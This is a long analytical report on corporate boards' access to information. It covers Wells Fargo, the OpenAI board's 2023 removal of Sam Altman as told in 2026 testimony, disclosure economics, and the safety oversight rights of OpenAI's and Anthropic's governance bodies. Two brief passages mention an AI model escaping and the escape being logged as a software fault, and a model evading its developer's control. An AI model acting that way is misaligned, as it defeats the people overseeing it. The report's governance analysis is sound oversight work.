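The claim against the board did not depend on anyone having lied to it. The skeptics are right about a board that has no reporting rules, but a fixed reporting requirement would be a fairly easy improvement. Model safety would presumably count as a central risk for a frontier developer, so its directors have a legal as well as a practical reason to set one up.

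Directors who set up a reasonable reporting system and rely on it in good faith will normally have met the duty, even if an executive feeds it false information.

### Wells Fargo: 230 dismissals or 5,300

Wells Fargo's board had a risk committee and received reports on the problem, both of which Boeing's board allegedly lacked. Wells Fargo's directors still got the wrong idea of how big the problem was.

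Employees in the bank's branches had been opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for to meet sales targets. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. That month, management told the board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees. Directors learned from the settlement with regulators in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 over roughly five years.

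The two figures cover different periods and sets of cases, so the first could have been accurate. But a director who heard "230" would have thought the problem was local, while 5,300 dismissals suggested that something was wrong with the sales targets.

The bank's independent directors published their own investigation in April 2017. They concluded that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, had resisted scrutiny and had given the board incomplete reports that played down the problem. They criticized the chief executive, John Stumpf, mainly for being too slow to question her division, a failure of judgment rather than concealment. The directors had an interest in blaming management. Tolstedt did not give the investigators an interview, and her lawyers rejected the findings.

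Stronger evidence came in 2023, when Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. She admitted helping to prepare a memo in May 2015 that she knew would go to the bank's regulator and that left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct. Her admission is about deceiving a regulator, so it doesn't prove what she intended the board to believe, but it concerns the same month and the same missing number.

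The Wells Fargo case suggests that having internal auditors is not enough to uncover concealment. The bank's auditors generally found that the controls on sales practices were working. They checked whether the bank had procedures for catching misconduct, but mostly did not ask why there was so much of it.

Finding the true figure required no special expertise, however, because the bank knew whom it had dismissed and could count them. If the risk committee had asked someone outside Tolstedt's division for every dismissal over sales practices since 2011, by year and region, it would probably have seen the scale of the problem in 2015. The directors had little reason to ask because they already had a figure that seemed to answer the question.

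## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Unlike Wells Fargo's directors, who trusted a misleading figure, OpenAI's directors distrusted their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but they had few records to check him against. On November 17 the board announced that it had removed him. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

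The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a six-member board. Three members worked at the company full time: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three part-time overseers were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a research center at Georgetown University. These three held no equity in the company, according to the announcement by OpenAI (2023).

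Most of the detail came out in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went to trial. Witnesses testified under oath, some in video depositions, and lawyers produced messages and documents from the time. Sworn testimony is still one person's account, and several witnesses had something at stake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had founded a rival company. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified in October 2025, and he thought it was probably paying his lawyers (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

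### What reached the part-time directors

People inside OpenAI had doubts about Altman roughly a year before the part-time directors heard about them in any detail.

| Date | Information | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2022 | Murati's written complaints about Altman's management | Altman, to whom she apparently gave them |
| By late 2022 | Sutskever's thoughts of replacing Altman | Sutskever |
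| November 2022 | The launch of ChatGPT | Toner, from screenshots on Twitter |
| 2023, before the vote | Sutskever's concerns about Altman's honesty | Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, from Sutskever |
| 2023, before the vote | A 52-page memo with screenshots | The same three, from Sutskever, who got most or all of the screenshots from Murati |
| 2023, before the vote | Murati's own concerns | Directors, from Murati |

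Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things." She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice.

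If Altman knew that the directors would want to hear about the launch and chose not to tell them, this was concealment by omission. But launches are normally management's decision, and he may have thought this one too minor to mention. The episode is better evidence about the board's position than about his intentions. Nearly a year before the vote, the directors knew that the company could launch its most important product without their hearing about it. If they had then required notice of every launch, a later failure to notify them would have been much stronger evidence of concealment.

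The evidence about safety approvals is harder to interpret. OpenAI's deployment safety board was an internal review body, separate from the board of directors. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before this body had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model posed no great risk but the company needed to set strong precedents. Microsoft deployed the model, so her account does not show that Altman hid anything.

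Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, and that this was untrue. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board's review.

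The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's memo had a section on the same dispute. At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer's opinion depends on that assumption, which Murati's testimony contradicts.

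Even by Murati's account, Altman made the false statement to her, not to the directors. It could bear on whether the directors should believe him, but it was not concealment from the board. Any mismatch between what Altman and Kwon said could also have come from a misunderstanding, and Kwon was the obvious person to ask about it.

The allegation that Altman did not tell directors about his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund fits this report's question more closely. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) lists it among the alleged reasons for the dismissal. When Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his outside investments more generally, Altman said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped back from decisions where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

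The directors cited an accumulation of concerns about Altman and did not claim to have caught him in one decisive lie. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises, and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them.

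A pattern of incidents can be good evidence of deception even if each one has an innocent explanation. Suppose a board thinks there is a one in five chance that its chief executive is deceiving it, and then learns of five incidents, each twice as likely if he is deceiving it as if he is not. If the incidents are independent, they multiply the odds by 32 (2⁵), and the probability rises from 20 to 89 percent. The directors at OpenAI could not treat their incidents as independent, because they had heard about many of them from the same person.

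### One source heard twice

Toner testified that the process leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her. After Sutskever talked with the three part-time directors, either D'Angelo or all three asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with the memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

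The transcript of Sutskever's deposition shows how little of the memo he had checked:

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's view of the safety review | Murati, including all the screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
| The startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, describing a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | Did not speak to Lightcap |
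| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two |
| Stripe, a payments company, had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Firsthand |

Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested that the board might talk to some other employees, but he did not know whether anyone had, and could not recall discussing it with the other directors. He testified that he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety review, but that in hindsight he had not known. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for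 further investigation."

Directors also talked to Murati themselves, and Toner called those conversations a significant factor in the decision. They heard some of the same complaints from two senior executives, which must have felt like corroboration. If there was a 20 percent chance that Murati would have told five damaging stories about an honest chief executive, because she had misread him or resented him, her stories could multiply the odds of deception by no more than 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). In the example above, the probability of deception would rise from 20 percent to at most 56 percent, instead of 89 percent, and hearing the stories again from Sutskever would not raise it further.

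The many screenshots helped less than one might expect, because they could prove that somebody had sent a message but not that a claim in it was true.

The case against Altman also rested on evidence from people other than Murati. Sutskever had some firsthand experience, and the directors had dealt with Altman for years. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying, misleading or deceiving. They amounted to more than one independent source, though fewer than four.

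The board used Murati's material to support dismissing Altman, but she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and that her criticism was "completely management related." In her 2022 complaints, she had asked him to come to her directly when he was unsure how things were going.

Bloomberg Government reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos," while Reuters reports that she accused Altman (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Reuters is almost certainly right. Her 2022 complaints to Altman were about "chaos and churn," and Sutskever's memo used nearly the same phrase about Altman in a passage that came from her. Musk had left OpenAI's board in early 2018, and according to the company, Murati joined its leadership team later that year.

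### Why the information came so late

Sutskever, himself a director, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." A series of departures eventually produced that majority.

Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive shares more information with a friendly board. Sutskever's testimony suggests that subordinates may share less with such a board, because they expect it to side with the chief executive. Sutskever sent the memo only to the part-time directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear."

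The board's opportunity to dismiss Altman may not have lasted. Four of the six directors supported dismissal, but if one of them had changed sides, the vote would have tied. In October 2023, Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Sutskever talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

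The part-time directors noticed without help that Altman was not telling them things. Information from two full-time executives moved them to act, and one of those executives had waited for a board he thought would listen.

### The dismissal and the missing explanation

Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on November 16 and named Murati interim chief executive. The board announced its decision the next day, without warning OpenAI's main partners.

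The board announced that it had concluded, after "a deliberative review process," that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but it gave no examples. Readers could imagine anything from a forgotten email to fraud, and people online soon proposed many theories. By Sunday the directors had issued another statement that stood by the decision and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency," again without examples.

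Publishing the evidence would have been difficult. Much of it came from Murati, whom readers could easily have recognized as the source, and the directors had not verified the claims that Sutskever passed on. Publicly accusing someone of lying can also lead to a lawsuit. Altman, in turn, texted Murati that weekend wondering whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

The board might have managed without documents if Murati had been willing to vouch for the decision. According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could legitimize the dismissal. Toner thought that Murati herself was the person who could do that, but that she did not realize how much sway she had. Toner also complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much she had influenced the board.

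Murati, however, testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her messages show that she had heard one by early Monday, when she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons." It is unclear whether those reasons went beyond what she had told them herself.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman quit that Friday in protest. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup." These reports are secondhand, but they fit the difficulty the directors faced, since Altman's side was talking to the staff while the board said very little.

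Fortune (2023) reported that Murati soon moved to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the video site Twitch, giving OpenAI its third chief executive in three days.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, and said that he opposed the idea while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that he could not name. This is one participant's recollection, but considering a handover to a competitor on the second day suggests that the board had no settled succession plan.

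Executives told the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied to the effect that it would be consistent. There is a serious argument for this position, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might in some circumstances do better to close its business. Sutskever could imagine such circumstances but did not think OpenAI was in them. Toner's reply was also very unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at risk.

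On Monday, more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. That was about 94 percent of the staff, which Good Morning America put at around 800. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also offered to hire every OpenAI employee, which made the threat believable.

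The signatures are weak evidence of whether the staff thought Altman was honest. In their letter, they objected to "the process" by which the board had acted, and they had not seen the memo. Murati's name came first on the letter and Sutskever signed too, so the board had lost both of its main sources and one of its four votes.

The directors agreed on Tuesday, November 21, to take Altman back. He testified that he was willing to "run back into the burning building," but on conditions that included a stable new board that "would work with me." California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed him about another condition, that Nadella approve the new directors.

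Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, according to the messages OpenAI published when Altman returned. Campbell testified that she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

The board had full formal authority throughout, and no court, regulator or vote overturned its decision to dismiss Altman. It reinstated him because the employees and money that made OpenAI valuable could move to Microsoft within days.

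### What the board could have prepared

The directors could not have changed some of this in November 2023. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, supplied the computing power, and was free to hire whomever it liked. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft during the crisis as "below them, above them, around them," which she took to mean complete control. The directors also could not stop employees from preferring Altman.

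But the directors misjudged how strongly people would react. Sutskever said he had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way," so the board had no reason to prepare for a revolt. He also thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

Asking employees about the memo's claims risked alerting Altman. The lawyers who questioned Sutskever named six employees whom he or the board might have asked: Kwon, Lightcap, Yoon and three others. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of alerting Altman, the chance that at least one would do so was 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶). Directors who feared that Altman would then shut their discussions down had a reason not to ask anyone. On the same assumption, asking only Kwon would have carried a 10 percent risk, and he could have confirmed or undermined one of the memo's most specific claims.

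Other preparations would hardly have increased the risk of a leak. The directors could have written an account of what they had experienced firsthand, such as learning about ChatGPT from Twitter, without exposing any source. Before the vote, they could have found out whether Murati, who already knew about many of the incidents, would defend the decision in public, and looked for someone else if she would not. They could also have planned what to tell Nadella in the first hour. Their announcement predicted "a seamless transition" under Murati, but that plan lasted about two days.

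A specific explanation and a committed successor might have kept some employees from signing the letter and given the board a few weeks to complete an inquiry. Such preparation probably would not have been enough if Microsoft had made the same offer and nearly everyone had still wanted to accept it. The studies of succession plans described earlier suggest that preparation makes a dismissal less disruptive, but none of them covers a case in which the company's largest investor offers to rehire the entire staff.

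### Altman's answer

Altman denies deceiving anyone on the board. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU. He described "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion." Under cross-examination, he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying. He did say he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported.

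His explanation fits much of the evidence. A chief executive who moves fast, changes his mind and tells people what they want to hear could leave two colleagues with opposite impressions without planning to deceive either. It fits less well with the directors' account of a pattern that continued through repeated crises, because an executive who knows that the board feels uninformed can start telling it more. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing what Altman knew and intended on each occasion, which the public evidence rarely shows.

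Sutskever's change of heart is weaker evidence for Altman than it may seem. Days after the vote, he said publicly that he regretted his part in it. But he told the court in 2026 that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to save the company from destruction. He confirmed that he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying, and said in his deposition that this had clearly been his view at the time. He has criticized the haste and his own reliance on secondhand information, but neither criticism amounts to saying that the accusation was false.

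### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, conducted the only outside investigation. The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

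Several findings favor Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security, the speed of research, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers or partners.

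Other findings favor the directors. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. They had believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters the review had concluded that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

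The summary contains no finding on whether any particular statement by Altman was true. The directors gave their real reasons for dismissing him, but those reasons may have been wrong. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal is consistent with serious dishonesty or with none.

The finding about product safety is also narrower than it sounds. The directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they thought a model was dangerous. But overseers need to be able to trust the chief executive, because they depend on him to tell them when a model is dangerous. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher."

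Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis was more critical, and testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the evidence.

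After the review, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict of interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline might have brought complaints like Murati's to the directors a year earlier, though perhaps not if employees still thought the board was on Altman's side.

### What the 2026 verdict decided

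Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had filed both claims after the statute of limitations had expired, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

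The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

The jury found that Musk had missed the deadline and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out. The verdict therefore does not establish whether Altman was candid or whether the jurors believed Toner's testimony.

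## What AI safety boards are entitled to know

No rule required OpenAI's management to tell the directors about launches such as ChatGPT's. Such a rule would have given the directors an information right, which is an enforceable entitlement to receive, request or inspect specified information. Some information rights are much more useful than others against an executive who wants to hide something.

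### Why a promised report is hard to withhold

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people often gain nothing by withholding checkable information if everyone knows they have it. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the safety committee knows the chief executive has the score. If the committee assumed that an undisclosed score was average, or 0.5, any executive with a better one would show it. The committee would then infer that an undisclosed score was below 0.5 and lower its guess to 0.25. An executive with a 0.4 would now prefer to show it, so the guess would fall again, and so on until only an executive with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by showing it.

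Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the executive may have nothing to report. Suppose the executive has the score with probability p and shows it only when that helps. An executive without a score can't prove it, so the committee has to judge all silent executives alike. Those with a score below some cutoff t will then hide it. At the cutoff, showing the score and staying silent must look equally good, so t equals the average score behind a silence:

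t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

The first term in the top line stands for executives who have no score, whose models are average. The second stands for those who are hiding one, which is t/2 on average. Rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

| Chance that the executive has the score (p) | Scores the executive hides | Chance that a silent executive is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
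| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 90% |

The committee can't tell from silence alone whether an executive is hiding a bad score or never had one. But when executives nearly always have the score, few are silent because they lack it, so the committee can reasonably suspect that a silent executive is hiding a bad one.

The schedule has to be strict to have much effect. The chance that the executive has a bad score and hides it is 21 percent in the first row and 22 percent in the second, because an executive who has the score more often also has more opportunities to hide it. The chance falls only in the third row, to 9 percent.

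A right to ask questions barely changes p. If a director asks whether anything has gone wrong in testing, a dishonest executive can claim to have nothing to report, which is often true of honest executives. A right to receive a named report on a fixed date raises p close to 1, because somebody has to run the tests and compile the results. A chief executive who must submit twelve results also has to find out what they were, though this won't help if an engineer has logged a model's escape as a software fault.

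The requirement has to specify the report's contents as well as its date. Otherwise the chief executive could submit a report on time that covers only eleven of the twelve tests. The deadline also has to fall before the decision the report informs, or "the tests aren't finished" becomes an acceptable reason to release the model without them. A clause asking for "any other material safety information" is worth having, but it brings back Dye's problem, since the directors can't know whether there was any to report.

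The committee also has to be willing to infer a bad score when the executive doesn't report one. If it assumed an average score instead, the executive could hide every score below 0.5. A committee with a veto can avoid accusing the executive of hiding something by refusing to consider a release until the report is complete.

Both models assume that the executive can withhold a report but not falsify it. If a chief executive falsely reports that an AI system passed all twelve tests, the reporting schedule is useless unless someone can check the report against the original log. Scheduled reports therefore work best alongside a right to inspect records.

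### The rights on paper

Safety boards mostly have rights such as getting copies of what another board receives, being told about unusual events, and having access on request.

| Right | Who has it | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of safety information given to OpenAI PBC's board | SSC chair | Omission or selective reporting to the SSC alone | Anything kept from both bodies |
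| Approval of safety-related actions | SSC | Omission, if the SSC insists on named evidence | Omission of a test it has never heard of |
| Access to staff, research and models | OpenAI Foundation | False statements and selective reporting, once someone is suspicious | Omission that nobody suspects |
| Advance notice of certain major actions | LTBT | Omission or delay concerning those actions | A failed test before an ordinary release |
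| Approval of certain risk reports | Anthropic's board and the LTBT | Failure to submit a required report | Selective reporting within it |
| Inspection of company records | Directors of the company | False statements and selective reporting | Omission that nobody suspects, and anything unrecorded |
| Employees' anonymous safety reports, at least quarterly | Officers and directors, except any who are accused | Omission that an employee reports | Delay of less than a quarter, and anything employees keep to themselves |

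None of these rights lets a board directly detect that an executive was unaware of a problem. Records and employees' reports can help show whether the executive knew, but only if they include who received the information and when.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's rights comes from a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General (2025). It confirms that the committee can halt a release, but its clauses about information are weaker.

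The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of OpenAI PBC's board and its committees. He must receive all information "regularly shared" with that board, and any additional information it gets about the safety and security of AI. This protects him if management briefs the board but not the committee, though it doesn't entitle him to hear about a failed test that management reports to neither.

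The memorandum does not define "regularly shared." A quarterly safety summary would presumably count, but a one-off paper about a computing contract might not, even if the contract committed the company to a launch date that left too little time for testing. The memorandum also names no one to decide whether such a paper relates to safety.

Delaware's attorney general obtained much the same commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the chair as entitled to information shared with the company's "directors," while California's text refers to its "Board." The difference could matter if the chief executive informally told one director about a problem. Under Delaware's wording, Kolter might have a claim to hear about it, while under California's, OpenAI could argue that nobody had told the board. But the Delaware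 page is a press summary, and the difference may be unintentional.

Only the chair has these rights. Most other committee members sit on OpenAI PBC's board and receive its papers as directors. Like Kolter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has no seat on that board, but the memorandum gives him no right to attend its meetings or see its papers. He may therefore be entitled to less safety information than the bankers who sit on both boards.

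The memorandum also required the Foundation and OpenAI PBC to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but it remains unpublished. The memorandum describes the right only as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders cannot know what that practice was. The memorandum also refers to a written consent of September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain complained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this document was also not public and that the SSC's powers were poorly defined.

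The approval right works better against concealment if that contract lists the test results that management must submit with each request. The requirement then resembles the promised report in the economists' models. If the contract only requires management to ask for approval, an executive can submit eleven good results and leave out any bad ones.

### A strong right in the wrong hands

The memorandum's most generous information right belongs to the Foundation as a whole. OpenAI PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, advanced research, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI PBC can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

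This clause seems to cover engineers, test logs and unreleased models, and checking the log would probably expose a false statement about a test. But the SSC can't settle a dispute by itself. If the business refused a request, Kolter would need the support of the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the board of the business. Like any right to ask, the clause also does little about a test that nobody on the committee has heard of.

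California's attorney general negotiated better protection against concealment for the state than the memorandum gives the SSC. Senior people from OpenAI PBC must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year, with agendas set in advance. The memorandum doesn't schedule comparable meetings between the SSC and executives, although the unpublished contract might.

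The state also has a good rule about incomplete disclosure. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control or a move out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and if any required information is missing, it is "incomplete and not deemed filed." The 21 days presumably do not start until the information is complete, so leaving something out only delays the change. The attorney general can also hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense.

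OpenAI's committee could adopt the same rule for releases. A request to launch a model would not count as filed until it included the full list of tests and the result of each. Executives in a hurry to launch would then have a reason to be thorough. The rule would work best against omission and delay, since a false result would still satisfy it until somebody checked.

Enforcement also depends on the state. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and a court in San Francisco hears their disputes. Kolter is not a party, so he probably could not sue under it if OpenAI withheld a document from him. He could complain to the attorney general, but that would be a drastic way to obtain a test log. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reaches its decisions. If the records also listed what management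 had given the committee, investigators could later compare the list with what executives knew.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT can respond to concealment more forcefully than the SSC, but its clearest information rights cover a narrower range of events. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the LTBT elects directors through Class T stock, which has no economic value and carries no vote on matters put to shareholders generally. The trustees had to wait for their full power over the board; *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

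Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before it takes certain actions, under clauses that Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "protective provisions." In the charter as it stood in early October 2026, loops found that these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

This promise to report applies to events that may never happen. If Anthropic gave a powerful model to another company and the trustees first learned of it from the news, they would have good evidence that someone had broken a rule, but they would still have to ask whether the executives had thought the model fell below the threshold. A failed test before an ordinary release would probably not trigger a notice, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself.

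Commentators disagree about what the trust can do once notified. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a trust that can block important decisions. loops thought the notice was meant to let the trust act through the directors it elects. If loops is right, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to stop a transfer, or replace them in time. A few days' notice might give the trustees time to call their directors, but hardly enough to recruit four new ones.

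Because the trust has the right to approve certain risk reports, management must submit them to the trustees at a definite point. But the right mainly covers cases in which Anthropic compares its risks with those from other developers. If executives hid a test that undermined some other argument for safety, the report might never come to the trustees for approval.

Trustees also learn about the company by advising it. When Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic described the trustees as advising the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. Executives who want that advice have a reason to be open, as Adams and Ferreira would predict. But when executives choose which decisions to consult the trustees about, they control what the trustees learn through this advice. Anthropic also said that existing trustees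 select new ones "in consultation with the company," which gives management some influence over who oversees it.

Outsiders can now examine the arrangement. In early October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, along with the charter documents. Publication helps the trustees a little, because employees who can look up what Anthropic must tell the trust are better able to notice when it hasn't done so. OpenAI's employees can't do this because the contract there is unpublished.

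### Who can inspect the records

Directors of a Delaware corporation have a much broader right to information. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. The court has called this right "essentially unfettered in nature."

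Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, could therefore demand the full log for any test. The log would expose a false statement, and also selective reporting if they compared it with what management had told them. But they would need a reason to ask for it, and Wells Fargo's directors, who had the same right, saw no reason to use it.

Using the right also risks alerting the chief executive, who will probably hear of a formal demand because it goes to the company. The OpenAI directors who feared alerting Altman in 2023 would have faced this problem with any formal request for records. A scheduled report avoids it, because the executive has to hand it over whether or not the directors suspect anything. Timing is another problem. A lawsuit can take weeks or months, and neither a demand nor a lawsuit is much use if the model comes out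 in three days.

A chief executive who is also a director, as Altman and Dario Amodei are, has the same right to information as the rest of the board. He could use it to find out what the others were collecting about him. Delaware courts allow exceptions, for example when the board has openly formed a committee without that director, or when his interests plainly conflict with the company's. A board that starts to examine its chief executive's honesty should probably form such a committee early, although he would then know that something is going on.

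The people with the most explicit duty to oversee safety often lack a director's right to inspect the company's records. Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation, so Section 220 should let them see the Foundation's records, but it does not by itself give them access to OpenAI PBC's. Anthropic's trustees are not, as trustees, directors of any company in the group. They can ask the directors they elected to inspect the records, but those directors can share what they find only as far as their duty of confidentiality permits.

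The trust and the Foundation both own stock, so they also have a shareholder's inspection right, which is much weaker. A shareholder has to show a proper purpose, and since 2025 Delaware has limited most requests to formal documents, such as minutes and papers that the board received. Those could show what directors knew but would rarely reveal what an executive had kept from them.

### California's SB 53

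California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some directors information that originates with employees. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These companies must give employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. Those employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain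 kinds, such as a model helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter."

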